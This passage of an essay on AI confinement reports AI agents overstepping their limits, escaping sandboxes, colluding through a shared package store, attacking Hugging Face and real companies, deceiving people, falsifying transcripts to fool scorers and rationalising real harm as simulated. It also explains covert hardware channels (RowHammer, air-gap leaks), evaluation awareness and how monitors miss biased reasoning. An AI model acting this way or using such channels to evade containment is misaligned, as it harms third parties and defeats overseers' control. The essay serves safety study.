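Some unplanned effects stay inside the machine but break its internal barriers. One is RowHammer, which Babcock and colleagues mentioned. Computer memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. If a program rapidly opens the same row many thousands of times, it can flip bits in neighboring rows.

Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that parts of the industry knew of the problem by 2012, but nobody had studied its extent. His group then tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and, according to *RowHammer* (2019), found errors in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. A program without special privileges could cause these errors, and from 2015 other researchers built attacks that used the flipped bits to take control of a computer.

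RowHammer threatens the separation between programs, which even a verified kernel can guarantee only if the memory works as specified. It does not carry a message across an air gap, but a mind that used it to take over its computer would also gain the administrator's rights that the USB channel requires.

The history of attempts to fix RowHammer should make keepers cautious. Manufacturers called their next generation of memory RowHammer-free, but in 2020 Mutlu's group showed that it was still vulnerable. In 2023 the group described a second effect, RowPress, which a program triggers by keeping a row open for a long time instead of opening it repeatedly. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated RowHammer in the memory of graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reported another effect, which flips bits in cells that share a column with the disturbed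 row and can reach much further across the chip.

### A message or the mind itself

How much harm a side channel could do depends on how much the mind needs to send. At 1,000 bits a second, the rate of Guri's channel at three metres, a message of 1,000 characters (8,000 bits) would get out in 8 seconds. An AI model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, might fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250 years to send.

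| Rate | 1,000-character message | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits an hour | 42 days | 114 million years |
| 1 bit a second | 2.2 hours | 250,000 years |
| 1,000 bits a second | 8 seconds | 250 years |
| 21,600 bits a second | 0.4 seconds | 12 years |
| 300,000 bits a second | 0.03 seconds | 10 months |

A side channel may therefore leak a message long before it could leak a full copy of the mind. Even at the highest rate in these experiments, sending a full copy would take most of a year, and the keepers could notice it during that time.

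The larger figure would shrink if the mind had less data to send. A copy a hundredth of the size would take three days at the highest rate, although it would presumably be a much weaker mind. If the keepers store an encrypted backup outside the barrier, the mind only has to leak the key, and anyone who could reach the backup would then have the whole mind. Guri calculated that a 4,096-bit key would take about four seconds to send at 1,000 bits a second.

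The smaller figure matters most for designs that restrict what the mind can say. An oracle that gives one yes-or-no answer a day needs almost 22 years to send 1,000 bytes, but a side channel like Guri's can carry them in 8 seconds. Limiting the answers therefore achieves very little unless the keepers also close the side channels.

### Receivers, access and shielding

Most of these experiments depend on a prepared receiver. In *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025), for example, a computer sends ultrasound to a smartwatch, and both must be running hostile software. A confined mind with no accomplice would have nobody to prepare the watch, so its signals could go unreceived for years.

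Sun and colleagues weaken this reply, because ordinary commercial equipment received their signals. The signals imitated LoRa, a long-range radio standard for sensors and other small devices. Many cities already have LoRa receivers, which can forward what they pick up over the internet. A confined mind may therefore not need anyone to install a receiver, but somebody must still be waiting for the message and know what to do with it.

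Many of these attacks also require prior access to the isolated machine. The experimenters installed the transmitting program themselves, but a spy has to smuggle one in. The best-known break-ins to isolated networks used more ordinary routes. Guri's examples include Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that spread partly through infected USB drives. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a group of hackers who used USB drives to steal data from isolated government systems on at least three occasions.

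This reply does not help much with a confined mind, which is already inside the machine. The risk depends on how closely the mind controls the hardware. If it can run its own code, it has the access that Zhan and colleagues' program needed, which was only an ordinary user's rights. If it only produces text through a fixed program, it has far less control over the exact timing of memory use, and none of these experiments tested whether that would be enough.

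Shielding is the best defence against the known channels. Copper foil blocked Guri's signal, and a metal enclosure effectively eliminated the reception that Staat and colleagues had measured. Shielding blocks both incoming and outgoing signals, but standard emission tests measure only outgoing ones, so a device that passes may still receive signals. Zhan and colleagues point out that low-frequency magnetic fields pass through metal, though the magnetic channels they list reach at most 1.5 metres. The power cable also needs attention because it leads out of the shielded room. Guri considers shielding too expensive for general use, but the cost would hardly matter to people who thought they were confining a superhuman mind.

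Distance and noise lower the rates but don't necessarily reduce them to zero. Zhan and colleagues found that an older radio channel had a bit error rate of 38 to 50 percent through concrete walls. At 50 percent the receiver is only guessing, but at 38 percent each bit still carries about 0.04 bits of information, so a nominal 1,000 bits a second would shrink to about 42. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, give a more extreme case, in which one bit arrives every 17 minutes and a quarter of the bits are wrong. A program could still send a yes-or-no answer with 99 percent confidence in about five hours by repeating it.

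Putting a small computer in a metal room, with filtered power, no phones and a wide empty zone around it, would probably block every channel in the table. A data centre would be much harder to shield. Its thousands of machines would add noise, but a mind that ran on many of them might use them together as a stronger transmitter.

### Channels that nobody has looked for

These measurements cover only channels that someone had already thought of. Lampson doubted that anyone could know a list of channels was complete, and Proctor and Neumann called finding them all "generally infeasible". They also argued that an attacker may be able to use a channel even if developers find it too hard to remove.

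Proctor and Neumann described separate machines with no electronic connection as a safe but inconvenient alternative to shared computers, and considered them intrinsically free of covert channels. The heat experiment later passed bits between two such machines. This does not refute their main argument, which was about leaks through shared software and devices, but it shows how easily a careful list like theirs can miss something.

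Nobody can measure an undiscovered channel directly, but the rate of discovery is one kind of evidence about how many there are. New channels still appear almost every year, which suggests that the list is incomplete. Most of them are new sources of a familiar effect, such as radio or sound, and a metal wall stops a new radio source just as well as an old one. Discovering a new medium would be much worse for keepers than finding another way to use a known one. The memory effects are more troubling because RowPress and *ColumnDisturb* each involved a new mechanism that defences against RowHammer did not necessarily cover.

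Keepers could also compare independent searches to estimate how many channels remain undiscovered. Suppose two teams examine the same machine and each finds 20 channels. If 16 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, of which the teams have found 24. If only five are the same, the estimate rises to 80, which would mean the teams have missed 45. The method tends to underestimate the total when some channels are harder to find than others, and a superhuman mind would be most likely to find the hard ones.

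Another sign is agreement between theory and measurement, because a chip has less room for surprises if physicists can predict everything it does. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) compared real memory chips with the best existing models of RowHammer and RowPress. For one form of RowHammer, the leading model predicted that bits would change almost only from 1 to 0, but the chips showed changes in both directions. More detailed simulations then matched the measurements. This progress came more than a decade after the first thorough study of RowHammer, even though memory is one of the most common components of any computer.

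The most useful measurements would not depend on a list of mechanisms at all. For a radio band of width *W*, in which the strongest signal that reaches the outside has power *S* against noise of power *N*, information theory limits any channel to

*C* = *W* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits a second.

This limit covers every radio channel in the band, including those nobody has imagined. The standard is demanding, because even with a band of one megahertz and a signal a million times weaker than the noise, *C* is about 1.4 bits a second, enough to send a 1,000-character message in an hour and a half.

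*S* is hard to measure because it has to be the strongest signal that any software could produce, not the signal in normal use. Staat and colleagues came closest to a suitable method. On two devices, they tested every available input with 64 settings and 81 radio frequencies, whether or not they had reason to expect a response. On another device, a wallet, the most sensitive input was one that the chip's documentation marks only as "reserved". Keepers could run a similar search for outgoing signals, using an evolutionary algorithm that rewards programs whose signals a detector picks up outside the shield. A long search that found nothing would be much better evidence than a list of blocked channels, but only for effects the detector can register and programs the algorithm can find.

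## What AI systems have done inside test environments

Before releasing an AI system, developers and outside testers run it in a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment that limits what its programs can reach, and keep transcripts of what it does there. Nobody has yet tested a superhuman mind this way, but the transcripts are the closest record we have of confinement in practice. They provide evidence on whether a system can work out that its surroundings are artificial and whether it can get out of them.

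### Telling a test from real use

Researchers call the first ability *evaluation awareness*. To measure it, they usually show a model transcripts of tests and of ordinary use, and ask how likely each one is to be a test. The score, known as AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

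Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 0.83, which means that if it were given one test and one real interaction, it would mix them up about one time in six. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that this was still below a simple human baseline of 0.92, or about one mistake in twelve. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent, an AI that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps.

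*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure whether models can tell tests from real use without asking them. Researchers fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to the internal activity of six models as they read the prompts. For every model, the probe separated tests from real use with a score above 0.7, though the figures come from different prompts and allow only a loose comparison. The result shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that they use it, since test prompts and real ones differ in many ways that a probe could detect.

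Developers also count how often a model remarks that it may be in a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how often Beam made such remarks in safety tests and in ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests that tried to talk the model out of its rules. This comparison is a sensible check on how realistic the tests are, but the developers warn that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

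A model can sometimes recognise a test from the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes this from recognising a test by clues in the computing environment, such as odd file names. Many of the dangers that the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to AI, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test however carefully the testers disguised the files. Cannell's most demanding simulated worlds have the same weakness, because an inhabitant who suddenly holds the power to save or destroy everything has some reason to wonder whether someone arranged the situation.

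Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes tests for covert misbehaviour in which OpenAI and the research group Apollo edited models' reasoning. The models misbehaved more when the experimenters suppressed thoughts about being in a test, and less when they inserted such thoughts. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a later study of open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, in which the same kind of editing had small effects at most. It also cites evidence that what a model learns about tests in training may make it behave more safely even when it never mentions a test. Good behaviour in an artificial setting is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave outside it, though nobody can yet say how much weaker.

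A mind in a simulated world could gather clues that the world was fake over a lifetime, so it would have far more evidence than a single transcript of a few pages provides. Under the usual bell-curve model, a judge who scores 0.83 on one clue would score 0.97 after combining four equally good, independent clues, and 0.998 after nine. Clues left by one team of designers are rarely independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

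None of these experiments tests Chalmers's requirement that no information leak in, because all the models had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing. That writing includes published tests and discussions of how to test AI, so a model that spots a test may simply be recognising something it has read about. A mind that grew up in one of Cannell's fantasy worlds would know nothing about such tests, and even the experimenters' question would reveal to it that they exist. The scores therefore suggest that it would be hard to keep up a pretence in front of current AI systems, but they are very little evidence about a mind raised without that knowledge.

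A more direct example of an inward leak comes from the sandbox itself. In April 2026, AISI (2026) described placing an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent found out which organisation it was working inside, deduced who one of its human operators was, and worked out when some of the research there had taken place. Unlike Vinge's prisoner, who could not deduce by thought alone who was on duty, the agent could examine its surroundings for clues.

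### Two escapes to post a message

The most widely told escape of 2026 took place at the testers' request. Anthropic disclosed it on 7 April in its *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a simulated user gave an earlier version of the model a secured sandbox computer and told it to try to escape and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did both, and the researcher learned of it from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park.

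Anthropic did not count this as a full escape from containment, and *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a footnote explaining why. The computer that the model broke out of was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, and the model showed no ability to reach either the weights or Anthropic's internal systems. The notes still list the episode among the earlier version's bad actions, because the model leaked information while escaping, and they add that Anthropic considered the later version better aligned. The episode is evidence that the model was able to break out of the computer, but it gives little evidence of whether the model was inclined to, since somebody had told it to get out.

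OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that escaped its sandbox without being asked to. OpenAI had given the model a public programming contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The sandbox blocked outside access, and OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted its entry. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

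OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a rival company's AI, Claude Opus 4.7. The harm was slight, but the leak soon could not be undone, which is the problem with relying on keepers to audit and correct a release afterwards. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from its failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can halt it. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour and missed only what OpenAI judged to be minor.

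### The attack on Hugging Face

A much more serious failure developed at OpenAI between May and July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical account, each training or test run had its own isolated container. Many containers had no internet access and could install software only through a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. In most settings, agents in different runs were not supposed to communicate.

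The attempts to reach the internet began outside security testing. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to get to the internet by attacking the package store, but failed. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some of them had reached the internet through a flaw in the store.

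The package store was what Lampson called a storage channel. The policy forbade the agents to communicate, but the system's design allowed it. OpenAI had given them shared login details so that they could install packages, and they could leave notes without exploiting a software flaw. The seL4 proof rules out this kind of gap between policy and design for memory on one machine, but a large research network has many shared services that no proof covers.

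OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop what followed. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a security test whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. The security team removed the agents' access, blocked the known flaws and let testing resume on 7 July, but its leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

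The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI must exploit a software weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking so it could measure their full ability. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

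On 8 July the agents built a new board and regained internet access through previously unknown software flaws. They then turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, inferring that it might hold material related to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they used exposed passwords and more unknown flaws to run code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that handle users' datasets. They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

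METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Negozio's plan to keep several superintelligences in separate boxes relies on their having no direct way to confer, but these much weaker agents found one.

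Some agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and left without taking part. One hesitated over whether the attack was authorised, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion, before OpenAI noticed it, but that the company did not know whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, and it found no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, was for a different attack, in which agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Its investigators connected the two cases the next day, and OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

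That first disclosure described agents breaking into Hugging Face to steal test solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, later concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already reconstructed the flags by a shortcut, but believed the scorer would reject flags they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so attacking the other company did not raise their scores.

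METR's account is the best outside evidence on any of these incidents, but its three researchers spent just six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public, though METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report noted otherwise.

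OpenAI stopped the test, shut down the internal model that had driven the attack, and locked away its weights. It also removed the package store from that research environment and paused part of its training of new models. OpenAI already had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimated that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

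### Connections that nobody had closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them had ended in attacks on three real organisations. The models' task was to retrieve a flag from a fictional target in test environments built by Irregular, an evaluation company. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

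The worst damage occurred in a test whose fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

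Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and notified the victims four days later. The two victims it could initially reach had noticed nothing. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Irregular's test environments also led to incidents at two other developers. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) describes Meta's disclosure on 5 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a flaw to enter another organisation's systems, again because nobody had blocked internet access. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular's statement to the press that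 this was not a "sandbox escape". That is correct, but a barrier that operators wrongly believe is in place is no better than one that a model breaks through. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) also names Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, among those whose models were implicated that summer.

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks to attack but did not explain what they were allowed to do elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two challenges. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that the agents invented identities,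 sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain software. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the discovery to 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. AISI contained the activity within about an hour and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

| Incident | Why the barrier failed | Who noticed first | Delay |
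|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's email | weakness in the sandbox | the researcher who received it | none to speak of |
| OpenAI agents' message board | shared service open to every agent | an internal team | two weeks, and another seven or eight before managers grasped it |
| Attack on Hugging Face | unknown software flaws | Hugging Face | a few days |
| First three Claude incidents | misconfiguration | Anthropic, rereading transcripts | about three months for the earliest |
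| Fourth Claude incident | misconfiguration | Anthropic, rereading transcripts | about seven months |
| AISI's test | internet access allowed, limits unclear | AISI's security team | three days |

The simplest failures took the longest to find. A program's use of an open connection looks like ordinary traffic, while breaking through a barrier may set off an alarm. Operators who prepare only for clever attacks may neglect the inspection that would have prevented at least four of these cases.

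### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

Chalmers worried that a mind in a simulated world would realise where it was. Some of the Claude models instead mistook the real world for a simulation. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the year 2026 looked staged. The internal research model concluded after a long investigation that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

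Anthropic at first accepted that the models had believed this, but withdrew that claim, at least in so strong a form, in its later assessment. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more willing to mention possible harm, but it still attacked. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence separately, without the task's history, they were much more likely to judge it real. The model could apparently interpret the evidence, but did so less accurately when the correct conclusion would have ended its task.

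Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. One of the company's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. The AI wardens that protected people from manipulation in Wachowiak and colleagues' trial could fail in the same way.

In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so the improvement may not carry over to the real internet. Anthropic found no single cause in its training for the bias. But an AI that has been in many simulations can easily justify treating the next setting as simulated too, and developers who confine it in simulations before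 releasing it may have taught it that its actions harm no one.

### The incidents and Vinge's claim

None of these systems was superhuman in Vinge's sense of a mind far beyond its keepers, yet they got through barriers at well-funded organisations that knew they were testing systems able to hack. A more capable mind should find the same barriers easier to get through. The 2026 evidence that ordinary sandboxes would not hold a superhuman mind is about as clear as evidence from weaker systems can be.

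But these enclosures were not strict. OpenAI's package store was connected to the internet and shared among agents, and the company writes that its controls balanced security against usefulness as it then understood the threat. In Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy's scheme, this falls between light and medium containment. Nobody had put these agents in a shielded room without a network, run them under encryption or limited them to a list of approved answers, so the failures did not test the strict designs. They do support the prediction that developers will choose weaker ones, partly for commercial reasons.

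The tasks also matter. With the usual safeguards off, testers had told most of these models to find security flaws, and one to escape. A model that attacks a real company believing it is the assigned target has misunderstood its orders more than it has defied them. This explains several of the Claude cases reasonably well, but not the agent with the spreadsheet, the agent that needed a missing file or the model in the programming contest, none of which had a security task. OpenAI had trained the model behind the Hugging Face attack to be persistent and to work with other agents, and found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings. Training an AI to persist at hard problems may also make it persist in trying to get around its restrictions.

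The agents escaped through technical flaws and open connections, and none followed the route Vinge described, in which keepers free the prisoner by acting on its advice. The people in charge contributed mostly by failing to monitor the tests, or by seeing what was happening and letting the test continue. AISI's agents did try to deceive people, but they targeted strangers outside the test and failed. The incidents are therefore good evidence for Vinge's conclusion about ordinary barriers, but almost no evidence for his argument that the prisoner would get out by advising its keepers.

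His point about speed holds up better, although the advantage came more from the number of agents than from how fast each one thought. After the attack, OpenAI told its responders to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That is quick for people, but in 30 minutes 1,200 agents do 600 hours of work, or 15 forty-hour weeks. Hugging Face kept up by using AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken people days.

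None of these agents escaped permanently. They gained access to outside systems, but their developers still controlled the machines that ran them. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself out, and OpenAI could still shut its model down and secure the weights. A superhuman mind with the same access might have gone further.

### Barriers that held

Every case described so far is a failure, but thousands of test runs presumably end every day with the model still contained. People have little reason to report those runs. The published AI-box games were not a fair sample for the same reason.

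Anthropic's first review is unusual because it gives the total number of runs. Six of 141,006 were harmful, or about one in 23,500. That rate does not measure the strength of a barrier, because the internet was open in some runs and closed in others, and most of the models may never have tried to leave. METR reports that tens of thousands of agents started the tests at OpenAI and about 1,200 joined the message board, which suggests a few percent. AISI's 19 actions in 122 attempts are a much higher rate, but they came from a few connected behaviours in a setting with no barrier to the internet.

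Failures go unreported too. Anthropic looked for its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and it found the fourth only while assembling transcripts for METR. Two of the victims would probably never have found out otherwise. Developers have nothing to disclose if they don't search, and they have reasons to keep quiet about what they find. The public record therefore leaves out most successes and an unknown share of failures, so it would be unwise to calculate an escape rate from it.

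A useful report of successful confinement would describe a test in which researchers told a capable system to escape a specified barrier, gave it plenty of time and monitored every channel, and the system failed. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the standard estimate would put the chance of escape below 1 percent per attempt, with 95 percent confidence. That estimate would apply to the system tested but would be little guide to a better one. OpenAI learned this when a more persistent model got through a sandbox where earlier models had given up.

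Test results also depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, to try to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Even with accurate logs, testers could record a success when the system had recognised the containment test and was staying inside only until it believed the test was over.

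## Whether a confined mind would be useful enough to keep confined

Many of the barriers that failed in 2026 were loose partly because developers wanted the agents behind them to do useful work. Stricter barriers might hold, but a mind confined that tightly might be so little use that its operators would have no reason to run it, or would soon be tempted to loosen the barrier.

### Too safe to be useful

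Chalmers makes the objection in conceptual terms: a truly leakproof singularity would be pointless, since a mind is useful to people only if it changes something they do. But this rules out only total isolation, which hardly anyone proposes. If a mind is allowed some effect, its value depends on which effects its keepers permit, and need not rise in proportion to the number of bits it sends out. A laboratory deciding whether to spend ten years on a line of research might gain more from a reliable yes or no than from a thousand pages of advice it doesn't trust enough to follow.

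Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is an unfinished dialogue on a reference website about an AI design that becomes less useful as restrictions are added. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob finds a danger in each version. She puts the machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon, hides its hardware from it, limits its answers to a few bits and fixes their timing. Finally she lets it send only proofs of theorems chosen in advance, to a checker that outputs a 0 or a 1 before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work, but says that it is "now useless". He sets a high standard because he wants a machine that could save the world from other superintelligences. Alice answers that hers could advance mathematics further than people would in two hundred years, and keepers with more ordinary goals might be very happy with that.

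The competitive form of the argument comes from Vinge, who expected that any rules strict enough to be effective would produce a machine "clearly inferior to the unfettered versions", so competition between people would favour the more dangerous machines. He was writing about rules built into a mind, but the reasoning applies equally to a barrier around it. He also thought that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so compelling that forbidding an advance only ensured that somebody else would get it first. *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* makes a similar point through an imaginary friend, who grants that an AI is safer if it may only answer yes or no to multiplication questions, but says that some other team will sooner or later build an AI and be less scrupulous.

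Vinge's argument assumes that the restrictions take away abilities that give people a competitive advantage. Drexler argued in a 2019 report that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that human oversight of design work adds value. A customer buying a bridge design, for example, doesn't need the machine that drew it to be able to send email. But he allowed that competition might favour systems that produce perversely appealing messages. Vinge's argument also assumes that the harm from a freer machine comes late or falls on someone other than its buyer, since competition would favour confinement if unconfined minds reliably and quickly ruined their owners.

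The time and money a barrier takes therefore matter a great deal. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy expect responsible developers, even in a race, to accept measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude. Work that takes a rival without a barrier one year would take a little over 14 months with a barrier that adds 20 percent to the time of every job, and ten years with one that slows work tenfold.

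Besides slowness, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy worry about barriers that are incompatible with researchers' usual tools or very tedious to set up. Graphics processors, for example, need driver software with low-level access to the hardware, which the designer of a strict container would want to forbid. They think a system that is usable only up to a point may be worse than one that is unusable from the start, because a researcher who reaches that point will break something essential to security in order to carry on.

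### What developers have restricted

Developers now sell their leading models as agents that search the web, run programs and work for hours without supervision. They also let outsiders use models that are not on sale. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes how the company ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model on its own infrastructure. Working largely independently, the system found a complete proof of the well-known conjecture on the third day, and the company then set it to work on related problems.

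There have been exceptions. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations to secure their software. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. So a limit on what people could use this class of model for replaced the limit on who could use it. Neither limit resembles a narrow channel, since even the selected organisations needed the model to read real code and report its findings at length.

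Isolation from the internet has lasted longer where the customer wants it. Governments have kept classified networks separate for decades, and in May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on such a network for US intelligence agencies. The model could read the agencies' files but not learn from them. The purpose was to stop secrets leaking out through the model, which is Lampson's original problem, rather than to protect the agencies from GPT-4. Analysts could read whatever it wrote.

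In October 2026, OpenAI similarly kept a model to itself but published the mathematics papers the model had written. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers, about 45 percent of which came with some computer-checkable code. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet, and that a race to understand them had begun. In the terms of the containment literature, a machine better than its readers at mathematics had sent them hundreds of long messages, which they hurried to absorb.

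Restrictions seem to last when somebody wants them for reasons other than confinement. An intelligence agency wants secrecy, and a company can protect its lead by keeping a model private. Restrictions that only make a model less useful tend to be brief or to give way to monitoring, as when OpenAI restored limited access to the model that had escaped to post its contest entry. This fits Vinge's prediction, but rivalry may not fully explain it. Anthropic, for instance, may have widened access because its safeguards were ready. No developer in these cases believed it was holding a mind far more capable than its own staff. One that did might accept much more burdensome restrictions, so these cases are weaker evidence of what frightened people would do than of how developers treat convenient barriers.

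### Pass or fail

The best reply to the usefulness objection is that people can check some valuable outputs without trusting their source. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that checking a proof takes little computation. Finding an *n*-bit proof by brute force can mean trying 2ⁿ candidates, while a checker only has to go through the finished proof once.

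Alice's last design can be set out as a procedure:

1. The keepers write a theorem in a formal language and choose a time limit.
2. The mind may send the checker one file, which should contain a proof.
3. The checker tests every step.
4. At the time limit, and never earlier, a device displays "pass" if the checker accepted the proof and "fail" if it did not.
5. The keepers destroy the file unread.

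If the checker works, a pass means that the theorem is true given the accepted axioms, whatever the mind wants. A fail is much less informative, because the theorem may be false, the proof may be too hard for the mind, or the mind may be withholding a proof. A hostile mind still has less freedom than in other yes-or-no designs, because it can withhold a proof but can't fake one. If the keepers submit 20 theorems and the mind can prove 12 of them, it can produce 2¹², or 4,096, patterns of passes and fails. An oracle free to answer yes or no for each of the 20 could produce more than a million.

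Even 4,096 patterns leave a hostile mind some room to steer its keepers. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* calls this a "potentially fatal obstacle" and suggests two precautions. Keepers can fix their whole strategy of questions in advance, though this may be a severe handicap. They can also give several AIs problems of varying difficulty and stop using any that seems to be holding back, but this requires knowing roughly how hard each problem is.

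Keepers may also want the proof itself. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano, who had just proposed the encrypted box, described how to reconstruct a proof from pass-or-fail answers. The keepers ask whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until they get a pass. Then they ask whether there is a proof of that length beginning with 0, or with 1, and extend the beginning one digit at a time. This gives them the shortest proof, or the first in dictionary order if several are equally short, so the mind has not chosen it to suit itself. Once they know the length, this takes about two questions per bit. Christiano thought that cleverer methods could extract a proof a trillion bits long in about 80 questions, though the last answer would be a complete message instead of a single bit.

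For this to work, the mind must never fail a question it could pass. Christiano imagined using a new mind for each question, rewarding it for a pass and destroying it for a fail, and assumed that each would care about this outcome above everything else. He later added a note saying the scheme "doesn't work at all" and crediting readers' objections. A commenter described one way it could fail, in which the minds all withhold harmless proofs until the questions reach a proof containing a hidden message that would lead to a release. They would do this if they expected to gain more from the release than they lost by being punished.

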